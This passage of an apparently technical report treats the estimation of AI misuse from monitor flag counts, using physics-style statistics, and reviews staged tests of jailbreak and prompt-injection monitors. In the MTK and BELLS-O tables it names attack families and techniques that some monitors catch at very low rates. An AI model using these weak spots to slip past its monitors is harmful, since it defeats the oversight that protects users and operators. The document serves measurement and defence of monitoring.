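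Sometimes the method gives no upper limit. Rolke and colleagues show a case with 5 events, a background of 2.5 ± 0.4 and an efficiency of 0.2. The upper limit is 85.9 if the efficiency has a standard error of 0.1, but there is no limit if the standard error is 0.15, because an efficiency near zero then fits well enough to allow any number of missed events. With more events than expected from background, a 90% interval has no upper limit whenever the efficiency estimate is less than 1.645 standard errors from zero, which means ρ is above about 61%.

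In simulations, the method failed to give a limit in 0.04% of runs when the true efficiency was five standard errors from zero, 8% when it was three, and 35% when it was two. These failures happen because the normal distribution doesn't rule out an efficiency of zero. Companies can avoid the problem by using the binomial distribution for their staged tests, since a monitor that caught even one labelled case can't have a recall of zero.

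### Giving every unknown a distribution

A full Bayesian calculation gives both recall and the amount of misuse, s, a probability distribution. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, start with a flat prior for efficiency (the equivalent of recall), which treats every value as equally plausible, and update it with the calibration count. They then combine the result with a flat prior for s and the probability of the observed events. Averaging over efficiency leaves a distribution for s alone, and the 90% upper limit is the value below which 90% of that distribution lies.

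The table compares upper limits for a month with no flags. Heinrich and colleagues published the Bayesian value for a ρ of 10%, and the values for 20% and 30% follow from their formula.

| ρ | Cousins–Highland formula | Cousins–Highland simulation | Bayesian, flat priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| 20% | 2.41 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| 30% | 2.54 | 2.60 | 2.84 |

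The Bayesian limits are higher because, under a flat prior for s, very large amounts of misuse are as plausible as small ones, and large amounts can only have gone unnoticed if recall was low. Uncertainty about recall again raises the limit by more as counts increase. With a ρ of 10% and no background, it raises the limit by 2.2% for no events and by 4.5% for 20 events.

When the monitor flags no events, the Bayesian limit is affected by uncertainty about recall but not by uncertainty about the background. The background is the expected number of false flags, and it is irrelevant here because a monitor that raised no flags raised no false ones. Heinrich and colleagues get a limit of 2.35 for every expected background from 0 to 8.

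The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the prior. Heinrich and colleagues tried a prior proportional to 1/√s, which gives more weight to small signals, and the coverage of their 90% limits fell to about 87% in places. With a prior proportional to 1/s and any background, the upper limit was zero whatever the data. With flat priors, the upper limit is infinite if the monitor catches none of the labelled cases in the calibration test. That is the right answer, because a lack of flags from such a monitor is no evidence of how much misuse there was.

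### How often the intervals are right

*Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) notes that no theorem settles whether averaging or profiling gives better coverage in small samples. *PHYSTAT Informal Review* (2024) argues that one can judge a likelihood only by the quality of the intervals it produces. Physicists therefore compare the methods by simulation. They choose true values for signal, background and efficiency, and simulate counts from them many times. They calculate an interval each time and see how often the interval contains the true signal.

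Rolke and colleagues simulated an efficiency of 85%, estimated from 100 calibration events. They varied the signal and the background from 0 to 10 each, and ran 10,000 simulated experiments for each of 600 combinations. Their 90% intervals contained the true signal close to 90% of the time, with only very small shortfalls. Further simulations brought the total to more than 25,000 combinations and gave similar results.

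In the Banff Challenge, the exercise with artificial data, Davison and Sartori used a version of profile likelihood with a correction for small samples. On 39,700 simulated datasets with very uncertain backgrounds and efficiencies, their 90% and 99% upper limits had nearly the right coverage, except that the 99% limits fell slightly short when the signal was small. Another 70,000 datasets combined ten separate counts, each with its own unknown background and efficiency. The method still worked well, though coverage again fell somewhat short for small signals.

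Davison and Sartori also looked for conditions in which the methods did badly. In the worst case they found, the true signal was one event on a background of three. Over 10,000 repetitions, 95% limits covered the true value 91.9% of the time with ordinary profile likelihood, 94.6% with the corrected version and 93.2% with a Bayesian method. These differences are too small to matter for most decisions about misuse.

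The choice of method matters more for claims of very high significance. For one of the ten-count datasets, the p-value for no signal was 0.00000077 with the corrected method, 0.00000031 with the ordinary one and 0.00000005 with the Bayesian one. The corresponding significances are 4.8, 5.0 and 5.3, so the method alone would decide whether the result passed the physicists' threshold of 5.

Methods that average over efficiency tend to produce limits and intervals that contain the true signal more often than their stated rate. Heinrich and colleagues calculated the coverage of their flat-prior limits for a background of 3 and an efficiency uncertain by 10% or 20%, and it was above 90% for every signal they checked. Conrad, Botner and colleagues, in *Coverage of Confidence Intervals for Poisson Statistics in Presence of Systematic Uncertainties*, found that intervals cover more than 90% when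 the true efficiency stays fixed across repeated experiments, and that the excess grows with the uncertainty. The excess disappears if every repetition has a new true efficiency, as if the physicists rebuilt the detector each time.

In most real experiments, the true efficiency stays the same but each repetition would estimate it differently. The same is true of a monitor's recall when a company leaves the monitor unchanged and retests it with new staged attempts, as long as attackers don't change their methods. Conrad and colleagues had only preliminary results for this case, with true signals of 3 and 6 events. Including a 40% efficiency uncertainty raised the coverage of 90% intervals from about 92% to about 94%.

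With 5 events and an expected background of 2, the same group's 90% interval for the signal runs from 0.40 to 7.95 if both background and efficiency are exactly known. An efficiency uncertainty of 40% raises the upper end by 40%, to 11.15, and leaves the lower end at 0.40, which fits the earlier result that recall has no bearing on whether there is any misuse. A background uncertainty of 40% halves the lower end to 0.20 and raises the upper end slightly, to 8.20.

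### A limit that tightened as recall became less certain

Conrad and colleagues found that when there were far fewer events than expected from background, the upper limit on the signal oddly fell as the efficiency became more uncertain. With 6 events and an expected background of 12, the limit was 1.65 if the efficiency was known exactly, 1.50 if it was uncertain by 20%, and 1.35 if it was uncertain by 40%. In the same situation, a company using this method could have reported a lower upper limit on misuse by testing its monitor less, because its recall would have been more uncertain.

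This happened because of how their method ranks possible counts. For each candidate signal, it ranks each count by comparing the count's probability under that signal with its probability under the signal that fits the count best. It accepts the highest-ranked counts until their probabilities add up to 90%. The upper limit is the largest signal for which the observed count is accepted.

Hill showed in *Comment on "Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics"* that the problem came from averaging over efficiency on both sides of this comparison. Efficiency doesn't affect the best fit when the count is below the background, because the best-fitting signal is then zero. But when the count is above the background, the best-fitting signal is positive, and averaging over efficiency makes it fit less well. High counts then rank higher than they should,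 which moves the range of accepted counts up, so a low observed count falls outside the range at a smaller signal.

Hill's fix was to average over efficiency only for the candidate signal, and to compare the result with the best fit at the best-fitting efficiency. The table gives both sets of 90% upper limits for 2 observed events and an expected background of 6.

| Uncertainty of efficiency | Conrad and colleagues | Hill |
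|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 20% | 1.53 | 1.57 |
| 40% | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 1.72 | 1.96 |

The problem arises only for counts near or below the expected background, so it would not affect the two-month example. But a monitor with many false alarms and little misuse to find could easily have such a count in some months. A simple check is to rerun the calculation with a larger ρ and make sure the limit doesn't fall.

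### Too many false discoveries

Averaging can also make a result look more significant than it is. *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, by Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, tested this for an uncertain background. The results do not cover uncertain recall, which does not affect a test for whether there is any signal.

A popular method calculates a p-value for each possible background and averages them over a normal distribution. For an expected background of 100, estimated from a control sample of the same size, results with a claimed significance of 5 had a true significance of only 4.2, as Cranmer had found earlier. False discoveries would then be almost 50 times as common as claimed. Profile likelihood had a true significance of 4.99 in the same case. Across all the cases tested with this kind of control sample, the averaging method overstated significance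 by up to two units and profile likelihood by at most about half a unit.

The normal distribution causes the problem, not the averaging. When the control sample is small, backgrounds far above the estimate are more plausible than a normal distribution allows. A gamma distribution has a longer upper tail and matches a Poisson control count. Cousins and colleagues proved that averaging over it gives exactly the same p-values as a standard test that never overstates significance.

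The shape of the distribution assumed for the efficiency makes little difference at ordinary confidence levels, but it can determine the result far out in the tails. When Conrad and colleagues replaced a normal distribution with a log-normal one, which can't go below zero, the width of a 90% interval changed by less than about 2%.

When a company tests whether misuse rose, and recall may have changed between the months, uncertainty about recall affects the p-value much as uncertainty about the background does in these studies. None of them simulated such a comparison. A company that wants to claim a very high significance for a rise should run its own simulation first, because an averaging method that was cautious for 90% upper limits may not be cautious at that level.

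### When the uncertainty is itself uncertain

All the methods so far assume ρ is known. A company that has tested its monitor on labelled cases can calculate ρ, but its estimate of how much recall drifts from month to month is often little more than a guess. Physicists have the same difficulty, and *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (Cowan, 2018) gives examples in which a stated error could reasonably be off by 50% or even a factor of two.

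Cowan treats the stated error as an estimate with its own relative uncertainty, r. The square of the stated error follows a gamma distribution around the true variance, as it would if someone had calculated it from repeated measurements. In an ordinary fit, moving an uncertain quantity by d stated errors from its estimate costs a penalty of d². In Cowan's model the penalty is

(1 + 1/(2r²)) ln(1 + 2r²d²)

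which grows much more slowly for large d. The model is equivalent to replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has longer tails, with 1/(2r²) degrees of freedom. A stated error with a given r is as reliable as one calculated from 1 + 1/(2r²) measurements.

The effect on a rise in flags can be large. Suppose correct flags rise by a factor of 1.6, counts are high enough to make counting noise negligible, and the company believes that recall typically drifts by 10% from one month to the next. On a log scale, the rise is ln 1.6 = 0.47, which is 4.7 times the typical drift.

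| Uncertainty of the 10% figure (r) | Equivalent number of measurements | p-value | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0000013 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 9 | 0.0008 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

The bottom row describes a company that has measured its monitor's drift only three times. Such a company has some evidence that misuse rose, but far less than a significance of 4.7 suggests. Measuring the drift more times would help, but collecting more flags would not, since counting noise is already negligible.

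In *Impact of errors-on-errors on the PDF determination from combined HERA data*, Canonero, Cowan and colleagues (2026) applied the model to measurements of the proton's structure. The standard theory fits these data poorly. Its χ², a measure of misfit, is 1363, when it should be near 1131 with a standard deviation of about 48. Allowing for the largest plausible uncertainty in the stated errors reduced χ² to 1306 and widened the error bars on the results, but hardly changed the results themselves.

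They also warn that intervals calculated in the usual way from this model may be too narrow. In the example above, with d = 4.7 and r = 50%, the penalty is 7.5. Taking its square root gives a significance of 2.7, which is too high, since the exact t distribution gives 2.0. Canonero and colleagues apply correction factors to reduce this kind of error.

The choice between a normal and a longer-tailed distribution does not depend on one's school of statistics. *Implementing Errors on Errors* (2025) compares Cowan's method with a Bayesian one and finds the same long-tailed shape in both. Someone still has to supply r, and Cowan suggests asking the people who estimated the error. *Summary of Aspen discussions on perturbative uncertainties beyond 7-point variations* (2026) recommends choosing a rough value, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, according to how reliable the stated error seems.

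### What more data and simulation cannot fix

Sinervo describes three classes of error. The first shrinks with more calibration data, the second comes from assumptions in the measurement, and the third comes from the theory used to interpret the results. For a monitor, the third could come from assuming that a single recall figure describes all misuse.

Errors from assumptions can be much larger than sampling errors. In the W boson measurement described earlier, physicists estimated that 1,344 of the roughly 38,600 candidates were background of one particular kind. The sampling error on that estimate was 82 events. To test their assumptions, they changed the cut-off that defined the background sample. They assigned a further error of 672 events based on the resulting shifts, about eight times the sampling error.

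Sinervo describes two common ways to turn such a range of results into a standard error. Dividing the range by √12 is right if every value in it is equally likely, while dividing by 2 deliberately overestimates the error. Suppose a monitor's estimated recall runs from 40% to 80% depending on which attack families the test includes. Dividing by √12 gives a standard error of 11.5 percentage points, or 19% of a recall of 60%. Combining this with the sampling error from 50 attempts gives a ρ of 22%. With 500 attempts, ρ would still be 20%.

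Even this assumes that real attacks fall within the tested range. Simulations can't test that assumption, because whoever writes the simulation decides how the calibration data relate to the real data. The coverage studies above generated the calibration counts and the main counts from the same true efficiency, or drew the efficiency from the distribution the method assumed. Good coverage in such a study shows that the method works if its assumptions hold.

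The standard 95% interval for the amount of misuse can be unreliable if a monitor catches staged attempts and live misuse at different rates. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of staged attempts but only 45% of live misuse, and a company calculates the interval from 300 correct flags and 50 staged attempts. The estimate is too low by a quarter on average, and the interval contains the true value only about 39% of the time. With 500 staged attempts, the interval is narrower around the same wrong value and contains the true value only about 1% of the time.

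## What staged tests show about monitors' recall

In a staged test, testers give a monitor prompts or conversations they know to be misuse and count how many it flags. Researchers have tested dozens of monitors this way, and recall ranges from almost zero to almost 100%, sometimes for the same monitor. Much of that variation comes from differences in the threshold and the kind of attack.

### Small changes in the threshold

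*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. The researchers ran each detector on four small open models from 2023 and 2024 and on twelve attack families (groups of jailbreaks that work in the same way). They set the threshold at the score that 5% of a sample of harmless prompts exceeded, so the detector should flag about 5% of harmless traffic.

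That worked only if the sample resembled real traffic. With a threshold based on 200 tidy, purpose-written instructions, a detector called MTK flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. On Llama-2, it flagged 24% of them and caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families. Resetting the threshold using real users' prompts reduced false positives to 5.4% and average recall to 57.0%. A company that made the same correction would see its true flags fall by 41% with no change in misuse.

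For a single family, a much smaller change can matter even more. MTK's recall on a family called SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. These rates come from 500 harmless prompts and 500 attacks, so the more sensitive threshold caught 443 more attacks and raised 11 more false flags. All 500 attacks contain the same underlying request, which probably explains why their scores are close together and cross the threshold almost at once. MTK also caught only 11.2% of 850 different requests with the same kind of disguise, so the low recall wasn't specific to that one request.

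A company could easily make a change of this size by accident. If it sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of 200 harmless prompts, the true false-positive rate will typically differ from 5% by about 1.5 percentage points by chance.

Working systems also need false-positive rates far below 5%. At a 1% rate, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 caught only 17.4%, even though it scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. The system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic flagged 0.05% of queries in total. Recall at a 5% or 10% false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to recall in a system like that one.

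### Uneven recall across attacks

The table gives MTK's recall on five of the twelve families, with 500 prompts each, at the 5% threshold based on real users' prompts.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
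| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

MTK reads the internal activity of the model it protects, so its recall changes when the company replaces that model. Moving from Llama-2 to Llama-3 would raise MTK's average recall by 30% and its recall on the Zulu family from 3.4% to 75.2%. The first stage of Anthropic's system also reads the main model's activations, so a new release of that model could change its recall too.

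Recall also depends on the detector's reference data. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half of them harmful. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new examples from the same sources and kept the test prompts unchanged, recall for the SAA family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

Language models used as monitors also have uneven recall, but in a different way. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user spreads a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests (a decomposition attack). In others, an email or other outside text contains hidden instructions to the agent (a prompt injection). The rest are harmless controls and transcripts in which the agent refuses. The table gives recall for five of the 17 monitor configurations, all using the same model (Gemma 4 26B), with at most 10% false positives.

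| What the monitor reads and rates | Decomposition attacks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, rated on its own | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation, rated for the intent behind the tasks | 95.6% | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation, rated for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Passages that a first model call quotes from the conversation | 93.2% | 99.5% |
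| User and tool messages only, with step-by-step reasoning | 94.9% | 22.0% |

Four of the five monitors look about equally good on decomposition attacks. On prompt injections, one of those four catches less than a quarter, and another has a false-positive rate of at least 63% at every threshold. The figures are slightly optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same harmless transcripts they used to measure false positives. Also, a single model wrote all the agents' replies.

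Pramod and colleagues' transcripts of refusals show that recall depends on what counts as misuse. When the agent refused the first harmful step, monitors that rate the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts with most models. They count these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. A company that wants to count attempts would treat the flags as correct and the unflagged refusals as misses, so it would calculate a different recall for the same monitor.

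The widest comparison of monitors, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers. On a set of 1,100 openly harmful prompts in eleven categories and 300 harmless ones, the best monitor caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged almost none of the harmless ones. Another set has 6,406 prompts that apply 13 jailbreak techniques to 720 requests. For one technique, 17 of the 19 monitors tested caught fewer than half of the attacks, and the median monitor caught 11.6%.

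Lakera Guard had the highest recall of the monitors tested, catching 95.3% of the jailbreaks in this set and three other collections. But it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in jailbreak form, so it was mostly detecting the form rather than harmful content.

Newer or larger models did not reliably catch more jailbreaks. Average recall on jailbreaks was 90.5% with GPT-5.2 as the monitor and 86.4% with GPT-5.4, which raised fewer false alarms. The smaller version of the open model gpt-oss had a recall of 67.3%, and the larger version had 88.2%. A company that switched from the smaller version to the larger one would see 31% more true flags from the same jailbreaks.

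An earlier version of the benchmark showed large gaps even without jailbreaks. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested monitors on 990 direct prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. GPT-4 caught all of the roughly 30 direct prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 30% of those in the "expert advice" category. LLM Guard, a tool for detecting jailbreaks, caught no direct prompts in nine of the eleven categories. The tests took place in January and February 2025, according to a blog post about the work, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, so the systems are now old. Some of the gap may come from disagreement about what is harmful, since no monitor in the comparison caught even half of the "expert advice" prompts.

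Test prompts can also favour particular monitors. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, a small Mistral model caught 97% of harmful prompts, far more than any other monitor. Another Mistral model had written many of those prompts. After a different model rephrased them, the small model's score dropped to 94%, and no other monitor's score changed much.

### What AI companies publish

Companies test their own monitors, but the figures they publish are easy to mistake for recall. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack Anthropic's models tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against their best single probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations. An attack counts as a success only if the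 probe misses it and the main model gives a harmful answer. The probe may therefore flag fewer than 98.6% of attempts, because the success rate leaves out those that the probe misses but the model refuses.

Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. The final system's rate is almost four times lower, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally hard to break and attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time.

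Many scores in OpenAI's system cards measure the main model rather than a monitor. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the 91.0% "confirmation recall" is the share of consequential actions for which the agent asked the user first. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for cybersecurity but doesn't give its recall. The card's cybersecurity scores, 97.8% on real conversations and 98.7% on synthetic ones, measure how often the main model's responses were acceptable. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests and warns that they don't represent normal traffic. The card summarises a longer internal report and omits anything useful to attackers, so OpenAI may know more about its monitor's recall than it publishes.

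An outsider can't use any of these numbers to convert a count of flags into a count of misuse. They measure how well the whole system prevents harm, which matters most for safety, but a system could score well because its model refuses nearly everything harmful, even if its monitor has very low recall.

### How much a test of m cases can tell

Suppose a monitor catches k of m independent test cases. The textbook interval for its recall, the Wald interval, is k/m plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly when the test is small or recall is close to 0% or 100%. If the monitor catches 50 out of 50, the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, as though 50 cases could prove that it never misses. The Wilson interval avoids this:

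(k + 1.92 ± 1.96√(k(m−k)/m + 0.96)) / (m + 3.84)

For 30 catches out of 50, the interval for recall is 46% to 72%, which this example has used from the start. For 50 out of 50, it is 93% to 100%. For the roughly 30 weapons prompts, all of which GPT-4 caught, it is 89% to 100%.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated several of these methods. When recall was high and there were fewer than 50 cases, nominal 95% Wald intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. Wilson intervals came close to 95%, as did the simpler Agresti-Coull intervals, which add two imaginary catches and two imaginary misses to the data and then apply the Wald formula.

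Anglin also calculated that a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires 145 test cases if recall is 90%, 245 if it is 80% and 320 if it is 70%. Halving the interval's width requires about four times as many.

The width of a recall interval in percentage points can be misleading when a count is corrected, because the count is divided by recall. If the interval is 85% to 95%, each true flag stands for between 1.05 and 1.18 cases of misuse. An interval of 5% to 15% is just as wide, but each true flag then stands for between 7 and 20 cases. To get the relative uncertainty ρ down to 10%, a company needs 11 labelled cases if recall is 90%, 100 if it is 50% and 900 if it is 10%.

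### Why similar prompts count for less

All of these figures assume independent test cases. The earlier example in which 50 staged attempts counted as only ten was an extreme case of clustering. For milder cases, Anglin, who studied several texts by one person, replaces m with an effective number of cases:

m_eff = m / (1 + ICC × (B − 1))

Here B is the number of cases per family. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between families. It is 0 if recall is the same for every family, and 1 if the monitor catches either all or none of the cases in each family.

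The twelve family recalls for MTK on Llama-2 imply an ICC of about 0.38. With that value, 50 staged attempts, five from each of ten families, count as about 20 independent ones, and ρ is 18% instead of 11.5%. Adding more attempts from the same ten families helps little, because m_eff can't exceed the number of families divided by the ICC, which is 26 here. Doubling the number of families, still with five attempts each, would double m_eff.

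Large benchmarks can therefore be less informative than they look. Tehabsim and colleagues ran 3,272 attack prompts on Llama-2. If these were independent, the 95% interval for recall would be about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. But recall varies across the twelve attack families with a standard deviation of 31 points. If the families are a random sample of those that users try, the standard error of their average recall is 31/√12, or 8.9 points. With only twelve families, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.20 instead of 1.96 and runs from 37% to 77%. For predicting recall on new families, the 3,272 prompts provide about as much information as 31 independent ones, fewer than the 50 staged attempts in the running example. Even 31 is an overestimate, because three of the twelve families are versions of the same attack.

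Many test prompts can also be variations on the same request. One collection that Waibl and colleagues used has 9,069 prompts based on only eleven requests. Testing a monitor on it can show which variations the monitor misses, but not much about how recall depends on the subject.

If families differ in size, resampling is often easier than the formula. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers and measured how many an AI reviewer found. Errors in the same paper tend to be caught or missed together, so the researchers drew whole papers at random, with replacement, recalculated recall 5,000 times, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A company can do the same with whole attack families, but it needs a fair number of them. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, a version of this method produced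 95% intervals that contained the true value only 91.7% of the time.

### When the mix of attacks changes

Recall over all misuse is an average of the recalls for each family, weighted by the family's share of misuse:

ε = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + …

The weights w add up to 1. They can change from month to month without anyone touching the monitor.

On Llama-2, MTK has a recall of 0.936 for the AutoDAN family and 0.034 for the Zulu family. If there were 400 cases of misuse in each of two months, and the first month's cases were split evenly between these families, recall that month would be 48.5% and the monitor would raise 194 true flags. If 80% of the second month's cases belonged to AutoDAN and the rest to Zulu, recall would be 75.6% and the monitor would raise 302 true flags, a rise of 56% with no change in the monitor or in the amount of misuse.

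The opposite shift, to 20% AutoDAN, would cut true flags by 56%. Misuse could then more than double without any rise in the count.

With two families, the change in recall is the change in one family's share multiplied by the difference between their recalls. In the earlier two-month example, recall had to rise by a factor of 1.6 to explain the whole increase in flags. If the monitor had these recalls for the two families and the mix started as an even split, a shift to 82% AutoDAN would raise recall that much. If the mix typically drifted by more than about 9 percentage points a month, the significance of the increase in flags would fall below 2.

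A 90-point gap in recall between families is extreme, and smaller gaps distort trends less. Suppose decomposition attacks go from half to 80% of misuse while total misuse stays constant. The monitor in the Pramod table that reads only user and tool messages has a recall of 94.9% on decomposition attacks and 22.0% on the other family, so its true flags would rise by 37%. The monitor that rates the agent's current action has recalls of 94.3% and 99.7%, so its true flags would change by less than 2%. A company that wants to follow trends should therefore give similar recall across families priority over high average recall.

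A monitor's recall on a benchmark also depends on the benchmark's mix of methods. MTK's recall on Llama-2 is 57.0% when every family is weighted equally and 51.3% when every prompt is. Waibl and colleagues ran nearly every request through the same set of techniques, which makes the comparison between monitors fair, but users probably don't choose their methods so evenly.

Flags over-represent the attack families that the monitor catches easily, so a company can't read the true mix of misuse directly from them. In the first month of the example, AutoDAN accounts for half of the misuse but 96% of the true flags. If reviewers sort the flags by family, the company can estimate the number of cases in each family by dividing its flag count by the monitor's recall for that family. For Zulu, 7 flags divided by 0.034 gives about 200 cases, which is correct. But the standard error is about 90 cases,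 and the method can't estimate a family that the monitor never catches, because that family produces no flags.

### Giving the monitor the same cases every week

Running a monitor on the same set of known cases every week can help show whether it has changed. A clear change in the number of cases it catches must then come from the monitor or from the model whose activity it reads.

Reusing the same cases is also more precise than testing on new ones. Suppose a monitor catches 120 of 200 cases one week and 138 of 200 the next. If the cases were different each week, the difference would be 1.9 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a change. If they were the same, the company can count the cases whose result changed. With 24 newly caught and 6 newly missed, the difference is (24 − 6)/√30, or 3.3 standard errors. The best estimate is that recall rose by 15%, with a standard error of about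 4%, compared with 7% for different cases. If the test cases have roughly the same mix as real misuse, the company can divide the second week's flag count by 1.15 before comparing it with the first week's.

Staged-test results should be kept separate for each family, because an overall score can hide large changes. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts with examples resembling the SAA family. On Llama-3, recall on that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With all twelve families weighted equally, overall recall rose only from 72% to 75%. But if half of real misuse belonged to the SAA family, the same change would more than double true flags.

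The choice of known cases can also bias the comparison. If a company collects them from its old flags, the old monitor will score 100% on the set, so no new monitor can score higher. A set of attacks that the old monitor missed favors the new monitor instead. OpenAI has a similar issue with the fixed set of jailbreaks it uses to test its main models. Attackers generated the prompts to beat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse on them than GPT-6 Astra.

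A fixed set also loses its value if developers train the monitor on it, because recall may then rise only on the cases in the set. OpenAI partly guards against this in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it did not use to generate training data. A company can take a similar precaution by withholding some test cases from the people who improve its monitor.

Even a perfect fixed test set can't detect a change in misuse. In the AutoDAN and Zulu example, a weekly test with equal numbers from both families would measure recall at 48.5% in both months, while true flags rose by 56%. Knowing that its monitor hadn't changed, the company might wrongly conclude that misuse had risen. The same can happen when people change their methods to avoid detection.

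Adding recent attacks to the test set makes it more realistic, but the results can no longer be compared directly with those from earlier weeks. To restore the comparison, the company can keep the old version of the monitor and run both versions on the new cases. It can also run both on the same live traffic, which needs no labelled cases. Suppose flags rose from 400 one month to 520 the next, after an update, and the old version would have raised 500 in the second month. The update explains only 20 of the 120 extra flags. The other 100 could come from more misuse, more false alarms or a mix of attacks that was easier to detect. Separating more misuse from an easier mix requires some estimate of what both versions missed.

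## Estimating recall from samples of live traffic

To find out what a monitor misses in real use, a company can draw a random sample of the conversations it did not flag, have reviewers read them, and count the misuse. If reviewers find 10 cases in 50,000 of a million unflagged conversations, the monitor missed about 200 in total. If reviewers also read the flags and uphold T of them, recall is

ε = T/(T + M)

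where M is the estimated number of missed cases.

Such a sample can distinguish a rise in misuse from a rise in recall, which flag counts alone cannot do. In the two-month example, correct flags rose from 200 to 320. Suppose recall was 50% in the first month, so the monitor missed 200 cases, and there were a million conversations each month. In the second month, the monitor missed 320 cases if misuse rose and recall didn't change, or 80 if recall rose to 80% and misuse didn't change. A sample of 50,000 unflagged conversations from that month would contain about 16 missed cases if misuse rose, and about 4 if recall rose. If the company concludes that misuse rose when it finds nine or more missed cases, and that recall rose when it finds fewer, it would be wrong about 2% of the time. It would need another sample to confirm that recall was 50% in the first month.

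### Why rare misuse makes this expensive

In that example, one conversation in 2,500 was misuse. Suppose instead that the rate is only one in 10,000 and recall is 80%. Then 100,000 conversations contain ten cases of misuse, of which the monitor flags eight and misses two. Reviewers would have to read about 500,000 unflagged conversations to find ten missed cases.

A count of ten missed cases has a relative error of 1/√10, or 32%. But missed cases are only a fifth of all misuse, and the company has already counted the other four-fifths by reading the flags. So the relative error in total misuse, and in the recall estimate, is a fifth of 32%, or about 6%.

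If recall is 20%, the same 500,000 reviews find 40 missed cases, so the estimate of missed cases is more precise. But the estimate of recall is less precise, because missed cases make up four-fifths of all misuse.

| | Recall 80% | Recall 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags per 500,000 conversations | 40 | 10 |
| Missed cases found in 500,000 reviews | 10 | 40 |
| Relative error of the missed count | 32% | 16% |
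| Missed cases as a share of all misuse | 80% caught, 20% missed | 20% caught, 80% missed |
| Relative error of recall (ρ) | 6% | 13% |

For U reviews and a misuse rate of p, the relative error of recall is approximately

ρ = √((1−ε)/(Up))

As recall approaches zero, ρ grows without limit in a staged test, but in a live sample it can't exceed 1/√(Up), which is 14% here. A staged test would need only 63 independent cases to match the 500,000 reviews if recall is 80%, and 250 if it is 20%. Staged tests therefore take far less work for the same nominal precision, but the live sample contains the attacks that people actually use, in the proportions they occur. Random sampling also avoids the problem of bunched flags, because reviewers would draw each conversation independently even if half of the missed cases came from one campaign.

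Small samples can give very misleading estimates of recall. In the first example, the monitor caught 240 cases in a million conversations and missed 160. A sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations has a 45% chance of containing no misuse, which would give an estimated recall of 100%. If the sample contains a single case, the estimate drops to 55%. Finding no cases is compatible with about 600 missed cases, and so with recall as low as 29%.

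*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked conversations with AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known problem patterns. In one batch, it flagged nothing. Dividing zero flags by any recall gives zero, so estimating the number of problems in that batch would have required checking a sample of the unflagged conversations.

### Which intervals work

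Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and need to know how much they missed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares nine ways to calculate a 95% interval for recall from two random samples, one drawn from the documents a search retrieved and the other from the documents it didn't. Webber simulated a broad range of searches, and a narrower set modelled on a legal search competition, in which 0.3% to 11.5% of the documents were relevant. For each set he tried 1,000 combinations of settings and drew 1,000 samples for each combination.

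| Method | Coverage, broad range | Coverage, legal searches | Average width, legal searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple binomial interval | 90% | 70% | 13 points |
| Normal approximation | 94% | 86% | 23 points |
| Normal, adding one imaginary success and failure to each sample | 95% | 90% | 27 points |
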